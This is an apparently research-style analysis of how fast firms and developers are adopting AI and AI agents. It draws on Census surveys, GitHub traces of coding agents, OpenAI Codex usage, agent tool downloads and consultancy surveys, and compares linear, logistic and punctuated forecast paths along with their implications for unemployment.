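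The executive survey finds much wider use of AI but equally little depth. Yotzov and colleagues report that 69% of firms across the four countries use AI, and that more than two thirds of executives use it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. As with productivity, about nine in ten report no effect on employment so far. Only 75% expect their firms to use AI three years from now, so on this measure few more firms will adopt it, and further growth has to come from firms using it more.

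Daily use, a measure of how intensively workers use AI, has so far grown about as fast as the number who use it at all. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 12% of workers used generative AI every day of the previous week in November 2025. That share had grown 32% in a year, while the share using it at all had grown 31%.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expect a 2.25% productivity gain. If capital per worker stayed the same, TFP would be 2.25% higher by early 2029, well above the gain Arnon projects for 2035. If capital instead grew in step with output, TFP would be about 1.35% higher, using the earlier labour share of 0.6, which is just under Arnon's figure. Employees at American firms expect AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Unlike firms' forecasts of their own AI use, these forecasts have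 no track record.

### Plans against actual use

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months with the share using it six months later, from 2023 to 2026. Firms first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate. TechInformed's press report says that firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied AI use would grow by over 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also says that just over 20% of firms in the fourth quarter of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The published fortnightly figures for that quarter average slightly less, at 20.4%.

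The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that businesses' predictions had an average error within 2 percentage points, with wide variation between industries. Assuming no change would have given a similar error, about 2 points after six months, because use rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. The late-2025 plans did better than that assumption. Fourth-quarter use averaged 17.5%, and the plans missed by at most one point, while assuming no change would have missed by about 3.

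A rise in planned AI use has also preceded one acceleration in actual use. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began climbing in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend and then sped up six months later, at the start of 2025.

Firms' plans were less accurate during 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share expecting to use AI within six months never exceeded about 23%. Six months after the last of those answers, in the survey ending 1 November, use was 25.0%. It had risen 5.5 points over the half-year, compared with the 3.5 points at most that firms' plans implied. The new name probably doesn't explain the shortfall, since it seems more likely to have lowered reported use than raised it. Firms again expected too little while adoption was accelerating. Professional services and finance had already adopted faster than they planned in the previous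 period, when the national totals looked accurate.

Firms' six-month plans can therefore improve a forecaster's estimate for next year when dividing a ten-year total into annual steps, and a change in the plans' direction is worth taking seriously. The plans are a poor guide to how much adoption will accelerate, and they would not show a jump that the firms did not expect.

Stated reasons for adopting AI predict even less. Highfill and Samuels compared the motives that early adopters gave for 2016–2018 with later results in their industries. Productivity tended to grow faster in industries where expanding the range of goods or services was a relatively strong motive. Labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly in industries where firms wanted to automate labour. The data cover whole industries, so they cannot separate adopters from other firms.

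### Telling a real turn from a survey artefact

When a survey's adoption curve changes, the first thing to check is whether the wording, examples or sample changed in the same month. If so, the figures before and after are better treated as two series. BTOS draws a new sample every year, so the level can shift even when the question stays the same.

Each national result has a standard error of 0.4 points, so two results have to differ by about 1.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For firms with 250 or more employees, the difference has to be about 4.5 points at the 2025 level of use, and it has to be larger now. From November 2025 to early October 2026, the national result fell between consecutive surveys five times out of 23, although use rose by more than 7 points over the period.

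The largest of those falls, from 18.9% in late January to 17.5% in early February, exceeds 1.1 points, but it compares two different panels. The panel behind the 17.5% figure was last surveyed 12 weeks earlier, when its figure was 17.3%, so its use had not fallen. In May, its figure was again lower than those from the surveys just before and after. Comparing each result with the one six surveys earlier removes most of this effect, because the bureau asks largely the same firms both times.

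The same comparison helps show whether the name "Super Intelligence" changed the answers. The first result under the new name, 24.2%, was lower than the one before, but it came from that same low panel and was 2.4 points higher than the panel's July figure. The second result was up 2.6 points over 12 weeks. The six results before the change had risen by 1.8 to 3.2 points over 12 weeks, or 2.5 on average. So the new name has had no visible effect on the yes share, though the results are too noisy to rule out a loss of up to a point.

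If reported AI use falls and "do not know" answers rise by the same amount, respondents may be confused, whereas firms that have stopped using AI should start answering "no". A decline in only one industry or size of firm deserves more doubt than one across most of them, particularly if someone picked it out after seeing the chart.

A source that doesn't depend on the survey question can confirm the direction of change in AI use. If large firms had been abandoning AI in 2025, Ramp's records should have shown cancelled subscriptions, although firms on annual contracts would cancel late. Firms' plans offer a second check, since those that intend to stop using AI should no longer say they expect to use it.

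Whatever the other checks show, a turn in the adoption curve should last through a full cycle of six surveys to count as real. The first full cycle with the October 2026 wording will be available in January 2027 and the second in April. Until April, two full cycles can't be compared to see whether firms' adoption is still speeding up.

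## Early data on AI agents

The official surveys mostly ask firms about AI as a whole, so they can't distinguish a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot from one that has an agent process its invoices. Evidence on agents comes from public code, one AI company's usage logs, counts of software downloads and consultants' surveys of executives. Few of these series start before 2025. They still matter because adoption could jump once agents pass the reliability threshold at which firms will delegate work to them entirely.

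### Traces in public code

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write, test and submit code from a description of a task. Unlike earlier tools, which completed lines as the programmer typed, they often leave traces that identify them. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces in 128,018 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted any of three: a file that gives an agent instructions about the project, a commit (a saved change to the code) that names an agent as author or co-author, and a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) with an agent's label or branch name.

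By 21 February 2026, 12.1% of the projects had agent files, or a setting that kept such files out of the public copy. Another 10.1% had agent commits but no such files, for a total of 22.2%. The upper estimate, 28.7%, allows for projects where agents leave no trace. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits, and the estimate assumes that commits reveal the same proportion of adopters among projects without agent files. The paper calls the result a very rough approximation. False positives are a smaller source of error, since a manual check of about 1,200 flagged files, commits and pull requests found that 0.5–1% were clearly wrong.

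The group's methods paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), had put adoption at 15–20% of projects in late 2025, so the lower estimate rose by about 7 points over the winter. The date of each project's first trace gives a more detailed curve. It steepened at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several rivals came out. Growth slowed from September to December but stayed faster than before mid-May. It picked up sharply at the start of 2026, which Robbes and colleagues connect with the more capable models released at the end of 2025.

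The curve looks most like several overlapping S-curves, as in Barr's three-wave index. A straight line doesn't fit, and neither does a single S-curve, which speeds up once and then slows for good. A punctuated path would include a flat stretch, and the curve never went flat. Anyone who fitted one logistic curve in December 2025 would probably have mistaken the autumn slowdown for the approach to a ceiling. An earlier version of the study had also found hints of a slowdown.

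Part of that slowdown may come from the sample, which was drawn in August 2025 from projects with a commit in the previous three months. Some of these projects must have gone quiet since, and a project without new commits can't adopt an agent. The pool of possible adopters has therefore been shrinking since September 2025, which slows the curve's growth whatever the remaining developers do. The upturn in early 2026 came despite this.

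The upturn also continued. A second run on nearly the same sample in early April gave 26.5–32.9%. The number of projects with a dated first trace went from 26,883 to 32,134 in six weeks, or almost 130 new adopters a day, against an average of 64 a day since January 2025. (The later run may have picked up a few old adopters that the earlier one missed.)

Because the curve records only a project's first trace of agent use, it can never fall. A project whose owner tried an agent once in April 2025 and disliked it still counts as an adopter. The curve also doesn't show how much projects use agents, which commits measure better. In the median project with agent commits, agents contributed to 6.7% of the commits made since adoption. About 35% of projects with agent files had no visible agent commits, while in 19% agents contributed to more than a fifth of commits.

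### Projects that start with agents

The sample of older projects leaves out projects begun after August 2025. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, ran the same analysis on 12,794 newer projects in April and found adoption of 71.8–76.2%, more than twice the rate among older ones. Among the newer projects with agent files, 41% had agents involved in more than a fifth of commits, compared with 21% of the older projects.

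Pooling the two samples gives a lower estimate of 30.6%, about four points above the figure for older projects alone. New projects make up 9% of the pool and 21% of its adopters. Adoption can therefore rise as new projects start and old ones fade, even if no existing project changes how it works. Much of the gain from electric motors similarly came only after new factories were built. Growth of this kind tends to be gradual because its speed depends on how fast new projects replace old ones.

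The newer sample probably exaggerates the difference, though. Projects had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within a few months of starting to be included, which is easier with an agent. The share with agent files was 44% among projects about half a year old and 72% among the newest. That gap could reflect very steep adoption, or it could result from the entry requirement, since a project that reaches 100 commits in its first weeks is especially likely to have used an agent. Many of the new projects are also tools for building or running agents, and their developers are not typical.

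Hidden use has the opposite effect. The median commit classified as human adds 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. The authors find it implausible that people suddenly write three times as much, and suspect that agents with their signatures switched off made many of these commits. If developers hide more of their agent use as agents become normal, the measured adoption curve will flatten before the real one does.

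### The same agent inside and outside OpenAI

GitHub data show whether a project has used an agent, but not what share of people use one. Usage logs are better for measuring that share, but they cover only one company's products. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, compared three groups with access to both ChatGPT and Codex. The figures are for June 2026. Output tokens are the units of text that the models generate.

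| Measure | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during a week | 36% | 33% | 89% |

The first two rows would lead to very different curves. Agents have hardly started among people with personal accounts when measured by users, but they are a sixth of the way to replacing chat when measured by tokens. The few people who adopt Codex use it heavily. An agent also generates a lot of text during a job, so its share of tokens overstates its share of work. Neither row is the right quantity to plot for a forecast of output.

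Since the product is the same in all three columns, the paper attributes the differences to the setting. OpenAI's employees have no limits on use, know the models well and learn from colleagues who build them. Outside firms have to sort out permissions, security and access to files first.

OpenAI's engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex by January 2026, while its legal and recruiting staff barely used it. In those later departments, Codex's share of tokens rose slowly to about 20% by early April, then reached 75% within a month. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling that rises from 20% to 75% in a month has a growth rate k of about 30 a year and takes under two months to go from 10% to 90%. That curve would put the share at only 2% in early March, whereas a gradual rise from near zero in January would put it near 13%. A slow rise followed by a jump fits better than a single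 logistic curve.

The April jump came from a company-wide effort to get staff using Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the January-to-March data would have had no reason to expect the jump unless she knew about the programme.

Outside OpenAI, the shift to Codex is slower but still quick. The average engineer with a business account produced 26.8% of output tokens with Codex in June, five times the share at the start of the year. If the ceiling is 100%, that growth implies a k of about 4.2 and a climb from 10% to 90% in roughly a year. The average legal user produced 1.9% of output tokens with Codex. If lawyers followed the same curve as engineers at the same speed, they would be about eight months behind. At OpenAI, the gap between engineers and lawyers closed in about four months.

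People who already have Codex are also giving it larger tasks. For a small sample of personal accounts, a model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The rise could reflect better models, more practised users, or both.

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June, which looks like the early part of an S-curve or the start of a jump. But OpenAI also opened Codex to free accounts and released desktop apps for Mac and Windows over the same period, so some of the growth may reflect wider availability. Limited availability also held back the adoption of hybrid corn in Georgia. The growth figure also includes any developer who moved from Claude Code to Codex, even though that doesn't increase the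 number of people using agents across the economy.

### The tools that agents download

An agent needs tools to do anything outside its own text, such as reading a database or sending an email. Developers publish many of these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein (2026) collected 177,436 such tools for *How are AI agents used?* and used a language model to sort them into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or clicking through a website. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026.

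Stein fitted this rise with a curve that is steepest at the beginning and then levels off, like a Bass curve without imitation. The series measures the mix of tools among people who already use agents, which has to level off somewhere, so its curve doesn't show how agent adoption is growing. Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, doubling in under two months on average, and show no sign yet of leveling off.

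The study does estimate a ceiling for general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and the fitted ceiling is 55%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 100%. The interval is so wide that this early data is consistent with growth that has already stopped or that continues until these tools make up all downloads.

Downloads are a loose measure of use. Each one records an installation, and a coding agent set up on a fresh virtual machine may install the same tool again. The counts leave out connectors built into chatbots. They cover 3,854 of the 19,388 collections of tools, and Stein warns that they may reflect developers' experiments more than firms' daily use.

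Growth this fast also makes it easy to mistake overall growth for a jump in one category. The number of collections with a tool that can make payments rose 34-fold in thirteen months, from 47 to 1,578, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in public tools of every kind.

One series in the study is closer to a real adoption curve. The share of new tool collections that show signs of a coding agent's help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, or about four points a month. Stein's best-fitting curve is nearly straight, but the middle of an S-curve would look the same. The 62% is in line with the 72% that Robbes and colleagues found among new GitHub projects two months later, although the two studies look for much the same traces and so miss much of the same agent use.

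### What companies report

Surveys of executives cover more than software. The consultancy McKinsey asks whether organisations are "scaling" AI agents in at least one business function, meaning that they have gone past experiments and pilots. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share doing so rose from 27% to 40% in a year among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, and stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

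Chance can't explain the 13-point rise among large organisations, given 595 respondents in 2026 and perhaps as many the year before. Some growth among smaller organisations could have gone undetected by chance, but perhaps three or four points at most. With only two readings, the data for large organisations would perfectly fit a straight line, the steep part of an S-curve or a jump that is halfway complete.

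In the McKinsey data, the share of large organisations that did not use agents fell only from 30% to 27%. Most of the rise in scaling came from organisations that were already trying agents out. For large organisations, a curve of any use would therefore look almost flat over the year, while a curve of scaled use would look steep. Among smaller organisations, both were flat.

Even serious use is narrow. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, though 31% of those at technology companies were scaling them in software engineering. The share of respondents who credit AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, so the extra deployment has not yet shown up in profits.

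Every quarter, KPMG, another consultancy, surveys American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue about agents. That frequency should make its survey the most useful of these for judging the shape of the adoption curve. The share of companies that had deployed agents was as follows.

| Quarter | Deployed agents | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 11% | – |
| Q1 2025 | 11% | 0 |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | +22 |
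| Q3 2025 | 42% | +9 |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | −16 |
| Q1 2026 | 54% | +28 |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | −1 |
| Q3 2026 | 62% | +9 |

The trade magazine HRO Today reported the first three readings, which were 11% for two quarters and then a tripling to 33%. These look like a classic jump, and the 42% in KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) appeared to continue it. The figure then fell by more than a third in one quarter and doubled in the next.

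KPMG reports 130 respondents for each of the last two quarters of 2025. In random samples of that size, each share would have a standard error of about 4 points, and a fall of 16 points would be nearly three standard errors of the difference. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, unless the two groups of executives happened to be very different. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) suggests that leaders had become stricter about what counts as a true agent. On this reading, the companies had kept all their agents but stopped calling some of them agents.

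If so, they relaxed again very quickly. KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) reports the rebound to 54%. The slides for the same survey, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), show that the share of companies piloting agents fell from 62% to 30% in the same quarter that deployment rose from 26% to 54%. The two shares add up to 88% before and 84% after, so most of the swing was between pilot and deployment, and each executive decides where one ends and the other begins. The survey had also just become part of a new global study, and that kind of change can move a series as much as new wording did in the Census figures.

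In that release, KPMG describes the trend as a rise from 12% to 33% to 54%. KPMG omits the 42% and the 26%, and dates the 33% to 2024, a year too early. A forecaster using these figures would get a smooth curve with the wrong dates.

A straight line fitted to all eight readings rises about 7 percentage points a quarter and typically misses a reading by 9 points. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% misses by about as much. The series supports the claim that many more large companies use agents than in early 2025, but it can't show which path adoption followed.

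KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) puts agent adoption in spring 2026 at 53% of companies, practically unchanged. Some adopters were nevertheless using agents much more extensively, as the share of companies coordinating several agents across a workflow doubled from 9% to 18%. In the third quarter of 2026, KPMG found that 25% of companies were developing or deploying systems of several agents, up from 6%. It describes the 62% in that quarter both as companies that have deployed agents and as companies "building, testing, or deploying" them. The broader description would include pilots, so part of the 9-point rise from 53% may again be due to a difference in definition.

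### Closer supervision and dropped agents

A company can use AI agents while trusting them less than before. KPMG reported that 63% of its respondents required a person to validate agents' outputs in early 2026, up from 22% a year earlier. (The slides give 57% for what seems to be the same practice.) The share that had named high-risk situations in which agents may not decide alone rose from 43% in early 2026 to 49% by the third quarter.

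These rules could mean that companies had bad experiences and pulled agents back, or that they moved agents into more sensitive work that they would not have allowed without such rules. KPMG, which sells advice on AI governance, prefers the second explanation. Either way, the rules matter for a productivity forecast because an agent saves less when a person has to check its work. The share of firms with agents can then rise while the gain from each use falls, and a forecaster who holds that gain constant will overestimate output in the early years.

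There is little direct evidence that companies have abandoned agents. The sharpest fall outside the late-2025 dip is in asset management and private equity, where KPMG surveys about 100 leaders each quarter. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, deployment there rose from 24% to 39% and then fell to 19%. In the survey of all industries, the share of companies reporting employee resistance to agents rose from 5% to 20% in the spring, and resistance might lead some to abandon them. But that share had dropped from 47% to 21% in one quarter of 2025, so it is no steadier than the deployment figure. Tinkoff and colleagues found that operating costs had constrained AI use for about one respondent in five, which would slow growth but not necessarily reverse it.

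Surveys of this kind report a net share. If 10% of companies drop their agents in the same quarter that another 10% start using them, a forecaster would see no change, even though a fifth of companies had started or stopped. The GitHub series has the opposite defect, since it keeps counting adopters after they stop.

### Growth rates compared

The growth rate k puts these series on a common scale. Each k in the table assumes a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, and a lower ceiling would make every k higher.

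| Series | Readings | k per year | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later-adopting departments at OpenAI, token share (Johnston and colleagues) | 20% to 75% in a month | about 30 | under 2 months |
| Engineers with business accounts, token share (Johnston and colleagues) | 5% to 27% in 5 months | 4.2 | 1 year |
| New tool collections built with agents (Stein) | 6% to 62% in 13 months | 3.0 | 1.5 years |
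| Older GitHub projects (Robbes and colleagues) | 22% to 26% in 6 weeks | 2.0 | 2 years |
| Large American companies (KPMG) | Fit to all eight quarters | 1.5 | 3 years |
| Large organisations scaling agents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 27% to 40% in a year | 0.6 | 7 years |
| Smaller organisations scaling agents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 22% to 22% in a year | 0 | – |

Gupta and Kumar assume a k of 0.85 for the Bay Area, which is between the values from the two surveys of large companies. BCG's 0.399 for AI in general is lower than the value in every row except the last. The table gives some support to forecasters who expect agents to spread faster than the internet did, at least in large organisations and in software.

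Picking a number from the middle would be reckless, though. The fast rows describe small groups with few obstacles, and they measure the share of people's AI use or of new software, where nobody has to replace anything old. The slow rows describe whole organisations and mostly reflect the obstacles they face. A forecaster can use a k from a fast row to estimate how quickly adoption can go once those obstacles have gone. Several rows are also based on just two readings, one of them taken during a spurt.

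### Why coding comes first, and how it can mislead

Most of the evidence of fast adoption concerns software. Programmers could adopt agents quickly because their work already sits in files that an agent can read and change. They can test within minutes whether the code runs and restore the previous version if it doesn't, so a bad commit that a test catches does little harm. The people who build agents are also programmers, and they started with their own problems.

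If coding is simply the first kind of work to adopt agents, its adoption is a preview of what will happen in other work. Adoption at OpenAI fits this pattern, since engineers started first and everyone else followed within months. Outside OpenAI, the number of Codex users is now growing faster among non-developers than among developers. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) took about 888,000 "skills", which are instruction files that people write to teach an agent a particular job, and matched them by meaning to some 18,000 descriptions of tasks in American occupations. The skills cover nearly the full range of occupations and are most common for work that researchers had earlier judged AI technically able to do.

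The same study also found that among occupations requiring a bachelor's degree or less, those with higher pay have more matching skills, while among occupations requiring a master's degree or more, those with higher pay have fewer. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that highly paid professionals can decide for themselves how fast to write down their routines for a machine. If the obstacle is professionals' control over their routines, better models won't remove it, and the adoption curve for coding will be a poor guide to the curve for surgeons or tax lawyers. The data are a single snapshot from July 2026, mostly of technically skilled early adopters, so they can't yet show whether the gap is closing.

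Coding can also mislead because it makes up so much of the data. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 1.8% of the world's workers, but Stein maps 92% of tool downloads to them, so any total based on those downloads mostly tracks programming. If downloads of tools for finance and business management doubled in one month, the total would rise by around 5%, which would be hard to notice in a series that normally grows by about half every month.

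A measure that weights each occupation by its size would barely show a jump in coding. Suppose agents went from doing 10% of computer and mathematical work to doing 80% of it within a year. That would be a major change for software firms, but the share of all work done by agents would rise by only 1.3 points, or about 0.3 points a quarter, which is well within the error of most surveys. A measure weighted by pay would show a somewhat larger rise, since programmers earn more than average.

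When Robbes and colleagues split their adoption curve by organisation, the total was smoother than many of its parts. ioBroker moved all 48 of its projects to agents almost overnight, Pulumi moved in waves, and Apache and Google added agents at a regular pace. ioBroker's switch raised the share of all projects using agents by only 0.04 percentage points.

Company size has the same effect in surveys that count firms. If every American business with 250 or more employees deployed agents in a single quarter, the share of firms with agents would rise by less than a percentage point, even though more than half of the workforce would then work for a company that uses them.

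## Which observations separate the shapes, and how soon

Even a large change can go unnoticed in the wrong series, so a forecaster has to decide in advance which series to watch and how long she can watch them before acting.

### When the decisions fall due

Some decisions that depend on the path of adoption are due very soon. CBO published its first baseline with an AI adjustment in February 2026, and the next is about two months away if it keeps to that calendar. Many firms are now setting their headcount for 2027. Trainees hired for a three-year programme in September 2027 will qualify in 2030, and students who start a four-year degree that month will graduate in 2031, when adoption on BCG's curve is rising fastest.

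Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* reports modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale in which rapid AI growth adds $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, while slow growth adds almost nothing. Even the rapid path would cover only a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO expects that year. One reason the gain isn't larger is that AI shifts income from wages, which the United States taxes at up to 37%, to profits, which it taxes at 21%. A budget office that picks the wrong path could still be off by about $200 billion in 2030.

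### The same job losses at different speeds

The speed of adoption matters more for unemployment. In Goldman Sachs' podcast *AI Exchanges* (2025), Briggs assumed that about 7% of workers in total lose their jobs to AI and varied only how long adoption takes. Unemployment rises by half a percentage point or a little less if adoption takes 10 to 15 years, and by 2 to 2.5 points if it takes one to three years.

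The estimate is based on a historical pattern. When technology raises labour productivity by 1 point, unemployment tends to rise by about 0.3 points over the next year, and the effect is gone after two years. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise labour productivity by about 15% once firms have fully adopted it. If that gain is spread over ten years, productivity rises by 1.5 points a year, and each year's rise adds 0.45 points to unemployment. If half of each year's effect lasts into the following year, unemployment is about 0.7 points higher in total. If the same gain takes three years, unemployment is about 2.25 points higher, which is within Briggs's range.

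By the same rough rule, equal steps over a decade give a peak unemployment effect of 0.7 points, and BCG's S-curve gives 0.9. A jump that delivers the whole 15% in two years gives 3.4 points, which is probably too high, since Briggs's own figure for fast adoption is at most 2.5. Whether there is a jump therefore matters much more for unemployment than whether adoption follows a line or an S-curve.

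Goldman Sachs has also varied the total. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman's January baseline was a peak rise in unemployment of 0.6 points, or one million more people out of work. According to *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse*, the peak doubles to about 1.2 points if adoption is faster or if AI displaces more workers than past technologies did, and reaches 2.4 points, about four million people, if both happen.

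A later estimate from Goldman Sachs raises the share of displaced workers to 9%, or 15 million people over ten years, and still puts the rise in unemployment below one percentage point in any year. Briggs compares this with normal turnover, in which American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate 29 million. Employers would have to create 5% more jobs to absorb 1.5 million displaced workers a year, and 25% more if all 15 million lost their jobs within two years.

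Goldman Sachs expects almost everyone to find new work eventually. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, disagrees. In his model, adoption follows a logistic path, and displaced workers enter a retraining system with limited capacity. The number displaced per year peaks at

total displaced × k/4

If 7% of workers are displaced in total, displacement peaks at 0.7% of the workforce a year with BCG's k of 0.399, and at 1.5% with the 0.85 that Gupta and Kumar use for the Bay Area. In an American workforce of about 167 million, those peaks are 1.2 million and 2.5 million people a year. When the queue for retraining grows too long, some workers give up looking for work and never return, so faster adoption permanently shrinks the workforce even though it automates no more work in the end.

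The main question is whether displaced workers return to work. Levy Yeyati points to American regions exposed to Chinese imports, where losses of jobs and wages lasted more than a decade and many workers left the labour force. Briggs relies on an average over many episodes of technological change, most of them slow. Neither kind of evidence covers a fast change that affects office work everywhere at once. The two partly agree on the remedy, since places in retraining schemes help under both accounts. In Levy Yeyati's model, more retraining capacity also raises the speed of adoption that is best for society.

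Job losses can also come suddenly even when adoption is gradual. Briggs notes that firms have tended to cut routine jobs during recessions, choosing the ones they expected to automate within a few years anyway. A recession in 2028 could therefore cause a wave of job losses that no adoption survey would have predicted.

Official evidence on job losses will come slowly. The Census Bureau has asked firms how AI affected their headcount only twice, two years apart. If it keeps to that interval, the next answers will come in the winter of 2027–28. In the latest round, Tabarrok notes, at least 92% of firms in every sector except information reported no change.

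### Extending the Census series

BTOS is the best public series for a test because the Census Bureau publishes it every two weeks. With the question unchanged, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in the survey ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the one ending 4 October 2026. That is 7.3 points in 46 weeks, or 8.3 points a year.

A straight line continues at that pace. For a logistic path, the forecaster converts both readings to log-odds, ln(A/(L − A)), and extends the line through them. With a 100% ceiling, the log-odds rise from −1.56 to −1.12, so k is 0.50. With a 50% ceiling, k is 0.69. All three paths pass through both readings.

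| Path | October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 24.6% | 32.9% | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 24.6% | 35.1% | 47.2% | 59.7% |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 24.6% | 32.9% | 39.6% | 44.2% |

Each survey has a sampling error of 0.4 points. This affects both the two readings that set each path and the one that tests it, producing an error of about 1 point a year ahead. The new "Super Intelligence" wording and the yearly change of sample could introduce a separate error of about 1 point. Together, these give an error of about 1.5 points, which the forecaster needs to consider when judging a new reading.

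Suppose the October 2027 figure is 35.1%, exactly on the curve with the 100% ceiling. With normally distributed errors, the odds in favour of that curve over the line are multiplied by

exp(d² / 2s²) = exp(2.2² / (2 × 1.5²)) ≈ 3

where d is the gap between the two predictions and s is the error. A forecaster who started with even odds would now put the high ceiling at about 75%. That is a modest gain for a year of waiting, and the result can easily mislead. If the line is the true path, there is still nearly one chance in four that the reading will land closer to the high-ceiling curve. The same reading does nothing to separate the line from the low ceiling, because the two predictions for October 2027 are the same to a tenth of a point.

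A second year of data would help far more than the first. By October 2028 the line and the high ceiling are 6 points apart. The error also grows, to about 2 points, because a small mistake in the slope matters more the further it is extended. A reading on either path would still shift the odds toward that path by a factor of about 90. The line and the low ceiling would be only 1.5 points apart, and a reading on either would shift the odds between them by a factor of about 1.3. Separating those two takes until October 2029, when the factor would be roughly 9. By then, the year covered by the British budget target will already have started, in April 2029.

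### Using all the readings

Using only two readings leaves out most of the series. Kent Applied lists 24 results with the question wording unchanged, and a forecaster can fit each path to all of them or only to the recent ones. The table gives the predicted share of firms using AI.

| Paths fitted to | Year | Line | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last readings | Oct 2027 | 32.9% | 35.1% | 32.9% |
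| All 24 readings | Oct 2027 | 31.8% | 34.0% | 32.0% |
| Last two six-survey averages | Oct 2027 | 35.2% | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| First and last readings | Oct 2028 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| All 24 readings | Oct 2028 | 39.9% | 45.9% | 38.8% |
| Last two six-survey averages | Oct 2028 | 46.2% | 53.5% | 42.4% |

In 2027, the straight line and the high-ceiling S-curve differ by 2 to 3 points whichever readings the forecaster uses, but the choice of readings moves every path by about 3 points. An outcome of 35% would match both an S-curve fitted to the whole year and a straight line drawn at the recent pace. A forecaster who picks the readings after seeing the result can therefore make any shape fit.

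None of the three paths fits the full series well, either. On a logistic path with a 100% ceiling, the log-odds should rise by the same amount every 12 weeks, but they rose by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.15 between successive six-survey averages. The difference between the first and last rises is about three times its standard error. A 50% ceiling fits no better, and neither does a straight line, which requires equal rises in percentage points.

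A change of sample may explain the speeding up. According to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Census Bureau replaces the whole sample every year, and it finished collecting from the old one on 26 July 2026. The final six-survey average therefore comes entirely from the new sample. The results on either side of the switch, 21.5% and 21.8%, show no obvious break. Within the old sample, though, the speeding up is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

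If the acceleration is real, adoption could be following several overlapping S-curves, spreading through the kind of social influence that Young showed can speed growth beyond the logistic rate, or starting to jump. A forecaster who lists only the line and the two logistic paths should keep some probability for other shapes.

### Six things to watch

The table shows what each shape implies for the observations most likely to tell the shapes apart. The yearly figures cover the two years after October 2026 and come from the paths drawn through the first and last readings.

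| Observation | Straight line | Logistic path | Punctuated path | Could tell by | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in log-odds of firms using AI (0.50 so far) | 0.41, then 0.36 | Ceiling 100%: 0.50 both years. Ceiling 50%: 0.41, then 0.29 | Near zero, then a spike | October 2028 | New wording or a new sample |
| New adopters a year per 100 non-adopters (10 so far) | 11, then 12 | Ceiling 100%: 14, then 19. Ceiling 50%: 11, then 10 | Few, then many at once | October 2028 | Firms that stop using AI hide new ones |
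| Use among firms with 250 or more employees (40.7%) | 56% in October 2027 | Ceiling 100%: 58%. Ceiling 50%: 48% | A leap within one or two surveys | October 2027 | Large firms may have a higher ceiling than small ones |
| Firms' six-month plans minus current use | Stays near 4 points | Ceiling 100%: 5, rising to 6. Ceiling 50%: 4, falling below 4 | No warning, or a sudden widening | Six months ahead, weakly | Firms expect too little when adoption speeds up |
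| Share of work hours that involve AI (6.3%) | 8.8% in mid-2028 | 10.1% in mid-2028 | A sudden rise | 2029 or later | Workers' estimates of their own hours |
| Breaks in independent series | None | None | Several in the same quarter | Two to three months after the jump | A definition that changes everywhere at once |

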